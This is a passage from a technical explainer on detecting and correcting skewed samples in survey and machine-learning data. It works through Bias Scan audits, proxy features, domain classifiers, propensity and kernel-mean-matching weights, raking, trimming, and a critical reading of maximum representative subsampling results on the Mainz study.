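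The team added such a bias to the training data for one subgroup, trained a classifier, and used it to make predictions on unbiased test data. The Bias Scan algorithm then searched combinations of features, such as sex and race, for the subgroup whose risk the predictions most overestimated. The team also proved that with enough training data and a sufficiently flexible classifier, the predictions approach the biased figure in the formula, so the model reproduces the full bias without adding to it.

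An audit can detect the bias if its score is higher than chance alone would explain. For large test sets, the threshold depends on the number of distinct feature combinations in the test data, M, and not on the number of people:

threshold = 0.202 M + 0.523 z √M

Here z is 1.645 if the auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 100 combinations, the threshold is about 28.8. If the model would be accurate without the bias, each person in the affected subgroup adds an average of log(Δp + 1 − p) − p log Δ to the score. For p = 0.2 and Δ = 4, this average is 0.193, so the audit needs roughly 150 test cases from the subgroup. For Δ = 1.5, the average is only 0.014, and the audit needs about 2,000. Any bias becomes detectable with enough test data, but a mild bias in a small group could easily go unnoticed.

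Experiments with records of 7,214 defendants in Florida mostly matched the theory. The exception was a logistic regression trained on data in which white women who had reoffended were overrepresented. The model had no term for the combination of race and sex, so it raised its risk estimates for women and white people in general. Bias Scan then had trouble identifying the right group. Adding the missing term solved the problem. A model that is too simple can therefore spread a bias to people whose own records were accurate.

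The audit compares predictions with true outcomes, so it needs test data without the same bias. If the firm in the invented survey tested its classifier on some of its own respondents, the predicted 50% would match the recorded 50%, and the audit would find nothing wrong.

### Why deleting education doesn't remove the skew

A model can still learn an education skew after the education column is removed, because other features, called proxies, can stand in for education. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) lists occupation, postcodes and surnames among the apparently neutral features that can reveal membership of a protected group.

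Suppose the agency's model has no education column but does have one showing whether part-time workers have office or manual jobs. In both the sample and the population, 80% of degree holders and 20% of people without degrees have office jobs. Need still depends only on education.

| | Estimated need, skewed sample | True need, population |
|---|---|---|
| Office jobs | 34% | 41% |
| Manual jobs | 52% | 57% |

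The model now flags manual workers, so it flags 20% of people with a degree and 80% of people without one, even though it has no direct information about education. It also underestimates need in both kinds of job, because the sample has too many graduates in each. It misses 84 people without a degree who need help but work in offices, where most of their colleagues are graduates.

The skew also makes the proxy look stronger. In the population, 63% of part-time office workers have a degree, but in the sample 86% do. Sharma's test for proxies avoids this problem by using the Bayes factor, which here is the share of degree holders who have office jobs divided by the share of other people who do. It is 80% / 20%, or 4, in both datasets. The test uses the most revealing value of a feature instead of an average over all values. For example, a column that identifies practising doctors doesn't help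 predict most people's education, but almost everyone it identifies has a degree.

Sharma's test covers one feature at a time, but occupation, income and employment status may predict a protected trait far better together than separately. Ceccon and colleagues measure how well the features work together by training a classifier to predict the trait from all the other features. Its AUROC is the chance that it scores a random member of the group above a random non-member, which is 0.5 if the features carry no information about the trait and 1 if they separate the groups perfectly. Because income is a strong predictor of education, the Census Bureau's 2020 weights could reduce the false jump in education levels without any schooling records.

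Deleting the proxies too would discard information about who needs help. In the population of 1,000 part-time workers, the rule based on occupation makes 422 errors, compared with 370 for the rule based on education. Without either column, the model must treat all part-time workers alike, and when trained on the skewed sample it again flags none of them and makes 510 errors.

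## How does a domain classifier show which features drive the skew?

A domain classifier predicts whether a record comes from the skewed sample or the reference sample. If both samples contain the same mix of people, it does no better than chance. Otherwise, the features that most improve its predictions indicate where the samples differ, and an analyst can convert its predicted probabilities into population weights.

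### Pooling the samples

The analyst keeps the features that both surveys recorded, combines the records, and labels each one 0 if it comes from the skewed sample and 1 if it comes from the reference sample. The analyst then trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label, leaving out the outcome column because the reference sample doesn't have one.

A flexible classifier can memorise its training records, and would then appear to separate even two random halves of the same survey. Hauptmann and colleagues used cross-validation to guard against this. They divided the records into five parts, trained on four, scored the fifth, and repeated this until every record had a score from a model that was not trained on it.

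The AUROC of these scores measures the total skew. In the polling example, the skewed sample has 600 degree holders among 1,000 people. Suppose a reference sample of the same size has 300 and education is the only feature.

| | Skewed sample | Reference sample | Chance of coming from the reference sample | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 600 | 300 | 300 / 900 = 33.3% | 0.5 |
| No degree | 400 | 700 | 700 / 1,100 = 63.6% | 1.75 |

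Suppose we pick one person at random from each sample. In 42% of such pairs (0.6 × 0.7), the person from the skewed sample has a degree and the other doesn't, so the classifier ranks them correctly. In another 46%, both or neither have a degree, and each of these ties counts as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.42 + 0.46/2 = 0.65.

In *An Approach to Identifying and Quantifying Bias in Biomedical Data*, De Paolis Kaluza, Jain and Radivojac (2023) define the amount of bias as the AUROC of the best possible classifier. They write that people typically treat two distributions as practically indistinguishable if this value is between 0.5 and 0.6.

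That convention is too loose for many surveys. For a single yes-or-no feature, the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the gap between the two samples' shares, so 0.6 corresponds to a 20-point gap in the share of degree holders. In the part-time worker example, a sample with 35% degree holders instead of 30% was enough to produce the wrong rule, but its AUROC on education would be only 0.525.

An AUROC slightly above 0.5 may also be noise. De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues expect their method to indicate some bias even in unbiased data, because its estimates contain errors. They therefore run it on simulated unbiased datasets and count a real dataset as biased only if its score is higher than nearly all the simulated scores. With two surveys, an analyst can get a similar benchmark by shuffling the source labels and retraining the classifier many times.

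### Why the odds give the weights

Let s(x) be the share of people in the skewed sample who have features x, and r(x) the share in the reference sample. If the samples contain n_s and n_r people, the pooled table has n_s × s(x) records of this kind from the skewed sample and n_r × r(x) from the reference sample. The odds that such a record comes from the reference sample are the second number divided by the first:

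odds(x) = (n_r × r(x)) / (n_s × s(x))

Rearranging gives the weight:

w(x) = r(x) / s(x) = (n_s / n_r) × odds(x)

Statisticians call r(x) / s(x) the density ratio. It is the post-stratification weight with the reference sample in place of the population. In the table above, the samples are the same size, so the weights equal the odds of 0.5 and 1.75, as before. Unlike post-stratification, a classifier doesn't need many people in every cell, because it can estimate the odds for a rare combination of features from people who share some of those features.

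The size ratio matters when the samples differ in size. A reference sample of 2,000 would include 600 degree holders, so a degree holder in the pooled table would be equally likely to come from either sample. Multiplying those even odds by 1,000 / 2,000 brings the weight back to 0.5. The Mainz analysis used 579 participants and 1,082 people from the Allensbach sample, so a participant with even odds would get a weight of about 0.54. The classifier's probability depends on how many reference records the analyst has, so it is not a response rate.

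*Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) proves the formula and points out that an analyst can duplicate or drop records from one source during training without changing the density ratio, as long as the size ratio uses the adjusted record counts. Omitting the size ratio multiplies every weight by the same constant, which doesn't affect the correction.

A good AUROC doesn't guarantee good weights, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the classifier in the example gave probabilities of 40% and 60% instead of 33.3% and 63.6%, its AUROC would still be 0.65. But the weights would be 0.67 and 1.5, and the weighted sample would have 40% degree holders instead of 30%. *KMM-CP* (2026), a paper on prediction under covariate shift, warns that classifier-based weights are sensitive to calibration and can vary greatly where the samples barely overlap. At a probability of 98% the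 odds are 49, and at 99% they are 99, so an error of one percentage point can double a person's weight.

*Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) deals with this by computing each record's weight from a classifier trained on other records and keeping the classifier's predicted probabilities away from 0 and 1. It requires analysts to choose any such limits in advance and report them. The type of classifier also matters. According to *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025), logistic regression gives the right density ratio when both samples come from the same exponential family, a class of distributions that includes the bell curve. Survey data mix categories and scales, so they may not meet this condition.

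### Ranking the features with SHAP values

The AUROC gives one figure for all the features together. To compare features, Hauptmann and Kramer use SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the features that produced it.

The classifier might give a respondent with a degree and a job an 80% chance of coming from the skewed sample. The average prediction over all records is 50%, leaving 30 percentage points to explain. The method starts from the average and adds the respondent's features one at a time. Until a feature is added, the method fills it in with values from other records and averages the resulting predictions.

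| Order | Education adds | Employment adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education first | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Employment first | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 17.5 | 12.5 | 30 |

With more features, the method averages over every possible order, or uses a shortcut that gives the same answer. A feature's overall importance is usually the average size of its SHAP values across all records, ignoring their sign.

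Importance ignores the sign, so it doesn't show which group the sample has too many of, but a linear classifier's coefficients do show direction. *EXPOSE* (2026), which applies the same idea to tissue images from two scanners, treats a feature with a large positive coefficient as typical of one scanner and a feature with a large negative coefficient as typical of the other. With survey data, comparing each feature's distribution in the two samples also shows which group is overrepresented.

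### The ranking for Mainz

Hauptmann and Kramer compared the Mainz participants with the Allensbach sample using a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, each built with some randomness. They averaged the feature importances over 50 runs and found that employment status, educational attainment and occupational group were the most skewed features, and sex the least. Their correction method, feature-weighted subsampling, uses this ranking to reduce the influence of the most skewed features.

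The ranking fits the 30-point gap in schooling that Chmitorz and colleagues found in a larger group from the same study. With that gap, a classifier using only schooling would have an AUROC of 0.65, the same as in the polling example.

The result for employment status is harder to interpret, because the ranking doesn't show whether Mainz had too many workers or too few. Part of the difference may come from the age limits. The Mainz study accepted nobody over 75, while the Allensbach sample had no upper limit and could include older people, most of whom would be retired.

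A feature can also be skewed even if it ranks last. The share of women was 10 percentage points higher in the larger Mainz group than in the Allensbach sample, which would give a classifier using only sex an AUROC of 0.55. Sex ranks last because other features separate the samples better. It also has only two values in these data, while a feature with many categories, such as occupation, gives a classifier more ways to tell people apart.

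All 50 runs used the same participants, so they don't show how much of the ranking is due to chance in who took part. With samples of 579 and 1,082, the standard error of the gap is about 2.6 percentage points for a trait that half of people have. Among 50 perfectly representative features, two or three would probably still show gaps of more than about five points. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) flags a feature as shifted only when its discrepancy is larger than random variation would produce. Random variation here includes both sampling error and small random differences between the two populations.

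### When importance and skew come apart

Hauptmann and Kramer assume that the features with the highest importance are those whose distributions differ most. This assumption can fail when features overlap in meaning. Suppose again that 80% of degree holders and 20% of other people have office jobs. Office workers then make up 56% of the skewed sample and 38% of the reference sample, although people with the same education are equally likely to have an office job in both samples.

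| Features available | AUROC of the best classifier |
|---|---|
| Education only | 0.65 |
| Occupation only | 0.59 |
| Both | 0.65 |

Occupation adds nothing once the classifier has education. A random forest may still assign it some importance, because each split in a tree usually considers only a random subset of the features, and occupation is the best substitute when education isn't among them. Yet weights based on education alone would also correct the share of office workers, to 38%. Retraining without each feature in turn would show that occupation is redundant, because dropping it leaves the AUROC at 0.65, while dropping education lowers it to 0.59.

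Splitting importance among related features can also hide a skew. If a survey records a person's highest certificate, years of schooling and university attendance, each might receive about a third of the importance that a single education column would have had. A less skewed feature could then outrank all three. In Mainz, the top three features are closely related, so the ranking is better evidence that education and work as a whole are skewed than that the three features are skewed in that exact order.

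A sample can also be skewed in how its features combine. Both samples below are half young and half degree holders, but the skewed sample has too many young graduates and too many older people without degrees.

| | Skewed sample | Reference sample |
|---|---|---|
| Young, degree | 400 | 250 |
| Young, no degree | 100 | 250 |
| Older, degree | 100 | 250 |
| Older, no degree | 400 | 250 |

A logistic regression with separate terms for age and education gives everyone a probability of 50% and has an AUROC of 0.5. A model that can learn combinations of age and education reaches 0.65. Hauptmann and Kramer acknowledge that the linear version of their method detects only linear bias. Dagdoug and Haziza (2026) warn in *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* that estimated response probabilities may be unreliable if a model omits important interactions.

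The flexible model's ranking is also easy to misread. Age and education would both have high importance here, although neither feature's own distribution differs between the samples. Raking on the two features separately would leave every weight at 1 and correct nothing, so the analyst would have to weight on their combination.

### Different questions can look like different people

A domain classifier learns any difference between two datasets, including differences in how the surveys asked their questions. If one survey counts a student with a Saturday job as employed and the other counts the same student as a student, employment status will help the classifier separate the samples even if their members are identical. Weighting would then distort the mix of people to compensate for a difference in definitions.

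Coding errors can have an even larger effect. If one file records a missing answer as 99 and the other leaves it blank, the classifier can identify the source of every such record. An AUROC close to 1 is a reason to check the columns before computing weights. A value that high can also mean that the samples really don't overlap on some feature. A column for place of residence would separate a Mainz sample from a national one almost perfectly, and no weights could fix that.

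The Mainz participants answered by telephone, while the Allensbach interviewers worked face to face and could clarify questions. This difference could explain some of the apparent skew, although questions about schooling are less susceptible to this effect than questions about mood or health. *EXPOSE* avoids the problem by training on matched images from the two scanners, so the differences are more likely to come from the equipment than from the tissue. To do the same, a survey analyst would need the same people to answer both questionnaires, which is rarely possible.

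A second reference sample can partially check the ranking. If a feature separates the skewed sample from both references, it is less likely to rank highly just because of one survey's wording. Hauptmann and colleagues ran their earlier subsampling method on the Mainz data with both the GESIS and the Allensbach samples. The method stopped at about the same point each time, leaving 119 to 171 participants with GESIS and 128 to 175 with Allensbach. This suggests that the total skew doesn't depend much on the choice of reference sample, but the study did not compare feature rankings.

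### What the ranking leaves out

A ranking describes how participants differ from the reference sample, but not why. The Mainz ranking could be the same whether the skew came from the city's population, from the health criteria, or from educated people being more willing to answer.

The cause of a skew may be missing from the data. Takada and Izumi (2025), in *Machine Learning for the Production of Official Statistics*, compared the records of Japan's largest private employment agency with official data on full-time employees who had changed jobs. In the second half of 2018, about 79% of people in the agency's records had a university degree, compared with 35% in the official data, and their average age was about 31, compared with 40. A domain classifier using only degree status would have an AUROC of 0.72, so education would probably rank high among the classifier's features.

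But Takada and Izumi trace the skew to the agency's business model, because its records cover only people whom employers will pay a fee to hire. Education and age partly indicate who those people are, and Takada and Izumi concluded that the recorded attributes were not enough to account for the selection.

An experiment by Hauptmann and colleagues shows that a domain classifier can have a low AUROC despite a large skew in a variable it doesn't see. They split California census records in half and removed 90% of the people with lower incomes from one half, which would raise the share earning more than $50,000 there from about 44% to 89%. Income alone would then have given an AUROC of about 0.72. They hid income from the classifier, treating it as the outcome that a reference sample lacks, and the AUROC was low even before any correction.

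### Predicting participation is not the same as reducing bias

A feature can separate the samples very well and still be unrelated to the outcome. For example, a firm might interview 1,000 people near its office on the east side of a city, so that 80% of respondents live in the east, compared with 20% of the target population. Employment could still be 66% on both sides of the city.

| | Unweighted | Weighted by side of the city |
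|---|---|---|
| Weights (east, west) | 1, 1 | 0.25, 4 |
| Estimated employment | 66% | 66% |
| Effective sample size | 1,000 | 308 |
| Standard error | 1.5 points | 2.7 points |

Side of the city alone gives an AUROC of 0.8, so it would rank far above education, which has an AUROC of only 0.65 in the polling example. But weighting on side of the city nearly doubles the standard error, and there was no bias for it to remove. Weighting on education moved the employment estimate by six points.

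Dagdoug and Haziza argue that, when adjusting for survey nonresponse, variables that predict who responds but are unrelated to the outcome can produce very small response probabilities, and therefore very large weights, without reducing bias. They say such variables are often best left out. For the same reason, the model that best predicts participation may not give the most accurate weighted estimates. In their simulations, estimates from machine learning methods ranged from almost unbiased to having sizeable errors, depending on the method and its settings.

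Statistical agencies can follow this advice only to a limited extent, because they normally publish one set of weights for every question in a survey. The side of the city where a respondent lives may be irrelevant to employment but important for commuting times. An analyst training one downstream classifier can be more selective. The skewed sample records the outcome, so the analyst can rank the features a second time by how well they predict it, and prioritize those that rank high on both lists.

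This second ranking can also be misleading if the outcome affects who takes part. In the earlier example, people without a degree were more likely to reply if they were out of work. Education would have ranked high on both lists, yet weighting on it made the estimate worse.

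## How are corrective weights computed, and what do they cost?

The choice of method depends on what an analyst knows about the target population. Raking needs only totals, such as the share of adults with a degree. The other methods below compare individual records, so they need a reference sample. Every method reduces precision, either because some people count for much more than others or because the analyst discards part of the sample.

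### Raking

Raking adjusts for one feature at a time, multiplying each person's weight by their group's population share divided by its current weighted share. Matching a second feature moves the weighted shares for the first slightly away from their population values, so the analyst repeats the process for all the features until the changes are negligible.

Suppose half of the polling firm's 1,000 respondents are under 40, compared with 40% of the population. As before, 60% of respondents have a degree, compared with 30% of the population.

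| | Respondents | After education | After age | After education again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40, degree | 360 | 180 | 169 | 173 |
| Under 40, no degree | 140 | 245 | 231 | 229 |
| 40 or over, degree | 240 | 120 | 125 | 127 |
| 40 or over, no degree | 260 | 455 | 475 | 471 |
| Share with a degree | 60% | 30% | 29.5% | 30% |
| Share under 40 | 50% | 42.5% | 40% | 40.1% |

After three adjustments, both shares are almost exactly right. Sarig and colleagues describe three ways to decide when to stop: after a fixed number of rounds, when the largest remaining gap in any share is small enough, or when the weights barely change between rounds.

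The age and education totals now match the population, but the weighted sample may still have the wrong share of people with each combination of the two. Among the respondents, the odds of having a degree are 2.8 times as high for people under 40 as for older people. Raking multiplies whole rows and columns of this table, so the ratio stays at 2.8 even if it is different in the population. Sarig and colleagues therefore advise against raking for estimates about a subgroup, such as young adults, if the analyst has data on how the features combine.

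An analyst can also rake on combinations of features. Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey Methodology* (2026) lists twelve sets of totals for a survey of US adults. Education appears in four of them, combined with gender, age, race and type of phone. None of the twelve covers employment, so raking on them corrects an employment skew only as far as employment is related to the features they do cover.

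The survey has 5,511 respondents but an effective sample size of 2,994, because unequal weights increase the variance of its estimates by a factor of about 1.8, known as the design effect. Some of that loss comes from deliberate oversampling. Neighbourhoods that are at least 75% Hispanic and have low levels of education contain 1.4% of US addresses but made up 9.5% of the households sampled, so people there would have needed smaller weights even if everyone had replied.

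### Propensity weights

Propensity weights are the odds from the domain classifier. Written in terms of p, the probability that a record comes from the skewed sample, the weight is

w = (1 − p) / p

multiplied, as before, by the ratio of the sample sizes if they differ.

Many descriptions of propensity weighting use 1/p instead, which is correct only when p is a person's actual chance of responding. The polling firm got replies from 20% of the degree holders it invited and 5.7% of the others. The inverses are 5 and 17.5, which have the same ratio as the correct weights of 0.5 and 1.75. But the domain classifier's p comes from the pooled table, where it is 600/900 for degree holders and 400/1,100 for the others, so the inverses are 1.5 and 2.75. Those weights would make degree holders 45% of the weighted sample, which is their share of the two samples combined, instead of the population's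 30%.

Analysts usually estimate p with logistic regression, which assumes that

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

The weight is then e raised to the negative of the right-hand side, so each feature multiplies the weight by a constant factor. Modest skews in several features can therefore combine to produce extreme weights. If five characteristics each double a person's weight, someone with all five counts 32 times as much as someone with none.

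The *balance* package limits this with a penalty called LASSO, which shrinks the coefficients and sets some of them to zero. The penalty reduces the variation in the weights but leaves part of the skew uncorrected. Sarig and colleagues show this with simulated data in which they know the population's true average happiness score:

| | Unweighted | Weighted | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average happiness | 48.6 | 53.4 | 56.3 |
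| 95% confidence interval | 47.7 to 49.4 | 52.2 to 54.6 | |
| Effective sample size | 1,000 | 527 | |

The weights removed more than 60% of the bias but reduced the effective sample size by nearly half. The weighted confidence interval still excludes the true average because it accounts only for random error, not for the remaining bias. With real data, the true average is unknown, so nobody would know that the interval had missed it.

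### Trimming extreme weights

Analysts often limit the largest weights after calculating them, and sometimes the smallest too. Pew Research Center trims at the 1st and 99th percentiles. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), a paper on consumer panels simulated by language models, uses the same limits and writes the rule as

w̃ = min(max(w, w₀.₀₁), w₀.₉₉)

where w₀.₀₁ and w₀.₉₉ are the two percentiles. Any weight outside that range moves to the nearest limit. In Pew's survey, the rule would change the weights of at most about 55 people at each end.

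Trimming adds bias because people with very large weights usually belong to the groups the survey had most trouble reaching. *Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes* (2025), a paper on measuring treatment effects, shows that this bias depends on how many weights exceed the limits and how large those weights are. It evaluates the result using mean squared error, the squared bias plus the variance.

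A percentile rule would change nothing in the polling example, since 400 people share the largest weight. If the firm instead caps all weights at 1.5, the weighted share of degree holders rises from 30% to 33.3%, and the employment estimate rises from 66% to 66.7%. The effective sample size rises from 727 to 771.

| | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 respondents, untrimmed | 0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
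| 1,000 respondents, trimmed | 0.4 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 100 respondents, untrimmed | 0 | 30.9 | 30.9 |
| 100 respondents, trimmed | 0.4 | 28.8 | 29.3 |

The cap makes the estimate slightly worse with 1,000 respondents and slightly better with 100. The variance shrinks as the sample grows, but the bias from the cap doesn't, so a cap that suits a small survey may be too strict for a large one.

### Kernel mean matching

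A domain classifier estimates probabilities, and small errors in those can produce large errors in the weights. Huang, Smola and colleagues, in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, avoid this step by choosing the weights that bring the two samples as close together as possible. Their method, kernel mean matching, needs a measure of how similar two people are. The usual choice is

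k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the two people's features, and σ sets how quickly similarity declines with distance. Similarity is 1 when their features are identical and close to 0 when they are very different.

The same measure gives the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance between two whole samples. If the weights w in the skewed sample and v in the reference sample each sum to 1, then

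MMD² = Σ wᵢwⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + Σ vᵢvⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2 Σ wᵢvⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first two terms are the average similarity within each sample, and the third is twice the average similarity between them. If people resemble members of the other sample as much as members of their own, the terms cancel and the MMD is zero.

Kernel mean matching finds the weights β that minimise this distance. Leaving out the parts that don't depend on the weights, the problem is

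minimise ½ Σ βᵢβⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − Σ κᵢβᵢ, subject to 0 ≤ βᵢ ≤ B and |Σ βᵢ − n_s| ≤ n_s ε

κᵢ is respondent i's total similarity to everyone in the reference sample, multiplied by n_s / n_r. A respondent who resembles many reference people gets a larger weight, while one who resembles many other respondents gets a smaller weight because the sample already has enough people like that. With education as the only feature, the average weights are again 0.5 for degree holders and 1.75 for the others.

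B caps each weight, and ε lets the weights' sum differ a little from the sample size. Huang and colleagues allow this leeway because the correct weights average exactly 1 over the whole distribution the sample comes from, but in a finite sample their average varies around 1 by chance. In their experiments, they set B to 1,000, which hardly restricts the weights.

The method needs a large sample when the skew is severe. Huang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the remaining distance, even with the correct weights, that is proportional to

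√(B² / n_s + 1 / n_r)

where B is now the largest weight that a correct solution would need. If B is 10 and the survey has 1,000 respondents, the first term is 100/1,000, the same as the second term would be for a reference sample of only ten people. This is a worst case, and the actual distance could be much smaller.

### Dropping records until the classifier can only guess

Maximum representative subsampling (MRS), which Hauptmann and colleagues introduced in 2023, discards respondents instead of weighting them. It proceeds in rounds:

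1. Train a domain classifier and score every respondent, using five-part cross-validation.
2. Drop the respondents whom the classifier most confidently assigns to the skewed sample. For the Mainz data, this usually meant one person per round.
3. Test whether a classifier can still tell the remaining respondents from the reference sample. If it can, start another round.

Everyone who remains in the subsample has a weight of 1. This prevents a few people from dominating the results, and analysts can use it with programs that don't accept weights.

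Correcting the skew reduces the effective sample size. In the polling example, dropping people to match the population leaves at most 571 respondents, made up of all 400 without a degree and 171 of the 600 with one. Weighting the full sample gives an effective size of 727. If the weights average 1, the largest exactly representative subsample is the original sample size divided by the largest weight (1,000 / 1.75 here). The effective size under Kish's formula can't be lower than that, because the squares of the weights can't add up to more than the largest weight multiplied by the sample size. Exact weights are therefore at least as precise as an exactly representative subsample for estimating a population average.

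When correcting a sample on many features, the rarest kind of person limits how many participants can remain, and the losses can be severe. In the 2023 analysis of Mainz, between 119 and 175 of the 579 participants remained, depending on the run and the reference sample. The standard error for a trait that half of people have rises from 2.1 percentage points with 579 people to 3.8 with 175 and 4.6 with 119.

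Subsampling also takes a lot of computation. Removing 500 people one at a time, with five forests of 200 trees in each round, requires training about half a million trees. Hauptmann and Kramer recommend the approach for small and medium-sized datasets.

### The soft variant

Hauptmann and colleagues also developed Soft-MRS, which keeps everyone and adjusts their weights gradually. In each round it trains a decision tree to separate the samples, then multiplies each respondent's weight by

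1.5 − p

where p is the predicted probability of coming from the skewed sample. Someone whom the tree places firmly in the skewed sample loses half their weight, and someone who looks like a member of the reference sample gains up to half. The paper's explanation of the two extremes has them the other way round, but only this reading fits its aim of giving more weight to people who resemble the reference sample.

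In the polling example, suppose the tree's probabilities are exact and take account of the current weights.

| | p for degree holders | Multiplier | p for others | Multiplier | Weighted share with a degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 1.14 | 52% |
| Round 2 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 1.11 | 47% |
| Round 3 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 1.08 | 42% |

The changes get smaller as the probabilities approach 0.5, where the multiplier is 1. The weights would eventually settle at 0.5 and 1.75. In practice the tree's estimates contain errors, so Soft-MRS stops after 25 rounds without a lower MMD. It is faster than MRS because it uses a simple tree instead of forests. Soft-MRS keeps everyone in the sample, so the loss of precision comes from unequal weights, as with the other weighting methods.

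### Giving less weight to the most skewed features

Most of the Mainz skew is in education and employment, but MRS has to match every feature. Hauptmann and Kramer argue that correcting a few badly skewed features requires many removals and can distort features that were already representative. Their 2026 version, feature-weighted MRS, makes the domain classifier rely less on the most skewed features.

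It begins with the importance Iᵢ of each feature in an ordinary domain classifier, and converts these into feature weights with a function called softmin:

fᵢ = exp(−Iᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(−Iⱼ / t)

The feature weights sum to 1, and the most important features get the least. The temperature t controls how unequal they are. Suppose education has an importance of 0.10, age 0.05 and sex 0.01:

| Temperature | Education | Age | Sex |
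|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

At 0.05, for example, education's weight is e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻¹ + e⁻⁰·²) = 0.135 / 1.322, or about 0.10.

The algorithm then drops records as before, but uses a random forest in which a feature's weight determines how often it is considered. A second version uses a linear classifier and multiplies each feature's values by its weight. At a high temperature, the method behaves almost like plain MRS. At a low temperature, the classifier seldom uses education, so it sooner becomes unable to separate the samples, and the algorithm drops fewer people.

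Hauptmann and Kramer applied the random forest version to Mainz with the Allensbach reference sample, and averaged the results over 50 runs:

| Method | People dropped | People kept | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MRS | 501 | 78 | 0.153 |
| Feature-weighted, t = 0.1 | 493 | 86 | 0.132 |
| Feature-weighted, t = 0.05 | 479 | 100 | 0.114 |
| Feature-weighted, t = 0.01 | 306 | 273 | 0.059 |
| Feature-weighted, t = 0.005 | 236 | 343 | 0.039 |
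| Feature-weighted, t = 0.001 | 143 | 436 | 0.032 |

This looks like an improvement, since more people remain and the samples are closer together. The larger sample matters especially in this study because only 29 of the 579 participants are in the smaller of the two outcome groups. If removals were unrelated to the outcome, plain MRS would leave about four of those 29.

### Why the stopping rule matters

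Plain MRS kept 128 to 175 people in 2023 and an average of 78 in 2026, although the participants and reference sample were the same. The most likely reason is that the stopping test changed.

In 2023, the test used a single decision tree and ended the process when the tree's AUROC was within 0.001 of 0.5. The team pruned the tree, cutting branches that didn't improve its predictions enough to justify the added complexity. Pruning can remove every branch, leaving a tree that gives everyone the same score and has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, even if a better classifier could still separate the samples.

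The 2026 study continued the process until the random forest's own average cross-validated AUROC was 0.5 or lower. A forest can detect weaker differences than a pruned tree, so the process would usually remove people for longer. Other settings also changed between the two studies, so the stopping rule may not explain the whole gap.

A rule based on MMD would lead to a third stopping point. Hauptmann and colleagues found that the AUROC levelled off near 0.5 while the MMD was still falling, so waiting for the lowest MMD would have required dropping more people.

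An AUROC of 0.5 doesn't prove that the samples match, especially when few people are left. With 78 people, chance typically moves the AUROC by about 0.03 in either direction, as much as a six-percentage-point gap in a single yes-or-no feature would add. The number of people kept therefore depends on the test's sensitivity as well as on the Mainz sample.

### Is the lower MMD a real improvement?

Hauptmann and Kramer's formula for MMD includes the feature weights. They replace the similarity measure with

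k(x, y) = exp(−Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ − yⱼ)² / 2σ²)

If education has a small feature weight, two people who differ only in education count as nearly identical. The MMD can then fall even if the education skew remains.

In the polling example, suppose the samples have 60% and 30% degree holders, and all respondents are identical on the two other features. With σ fixed at 1 and equal feature weights of one third, the MMD is 0.17. Lowering the weight for education to 0.10, as in the softmin example at a temperature of 0.05, reduces the MMD to 0.09, although the sample is unchanged and still has twice as many degree holders as it should.

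Whether this explains the Mainz results depends on whether those figures include the feature weights. Hauptmann and Kramer say their MMD results for eight public datasets are weighted by both features and records. For Mainz, they refer only to the distance between the weighted sample and Allensbach, which may or may not include feature weights.

The size of the figures suggests that they do include the feature weights. Even a perfectly random sample of Germans would have an MMD above zero, because of chance differences. Hauptmann and Kramer set σ to the average distance between people, so two typical people have a similarity of about e⁻⁰·⁵, or 0.61. For random samples of 436 and 1,082 people, the expected squared MMD with equally weighted features is then roughly

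(1 − 0.61) × (1/436 + 1/1,082)

This gives an MMD of about 0.035, compared with the reported 0.032 at the lowest temperature. If all features counted equally in the MMD, removing only 143 people would make the remaining Mainz participants match the reference sample at least as well as a random sample of Germans would.

That is very unlikely, because at this temperature nearly all the feature weight is on sex. In the larger group of Mainz participants, 62% were women, compared with 52% of the Allensbach sample. If the 579 had the same share of women as the larger group, removing about 120 women would have been enough to match Allensbach. The algorithm removed 143 people, so it may have done little more than balance the sexes, leaving most of the education skew in place. Hauptmann and Kramer advise against the lowest temperature because sex alone is not informative.

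The comparison with plain MRS is also less favourable to the new method than it looks, partly because small samples have a higher MMD by chance. The same calculation gives about 0.07 for a random sample of 78 people, nearly half of the 0.153 reported for plain MRS. The team also chose the feature-weighted method's other settings to minimise the MMD on these data, so the MMD isn't an independent check of the result.

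The samples did get larger, but the fall in MMD isn't good evidence that they are more representative. Recalculating every row with equal feature weights, or publishing each education group's share before and after, would show how much of the skew the method removed.

### Why the downstream model must downweight education too

Because feature-weighted MRS deliberately leaves some of the education skew in the data, Hauptmann and Kramer apply the same feature weights to the downstream classifier. Otherwise, they argue, the classifier would rely on the features that are still skewed. In a random forest, the trees then seldom use education to divide people into groups.

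This precaution makes sense if the sample misrepresents how education relates to the outcome. In the earlier survey, people without a degree were more likely to reply if they were out of work. A model that ignored education would at least not have learned the false difference between people with and without degrees.

But if the only problem is the mix of people in the sample, downweighting education can make a model less accurate. In the part-time work example, weights were unnecessary when the model used education. That model made 370 errors per 1,000 people, compared with 510 for the model trained on the skewed sample without education. Feature weighting makes a model more like the second one, because it keeps the surplus of graduates in the training data while making it harder for the model to distinguish them from other people.

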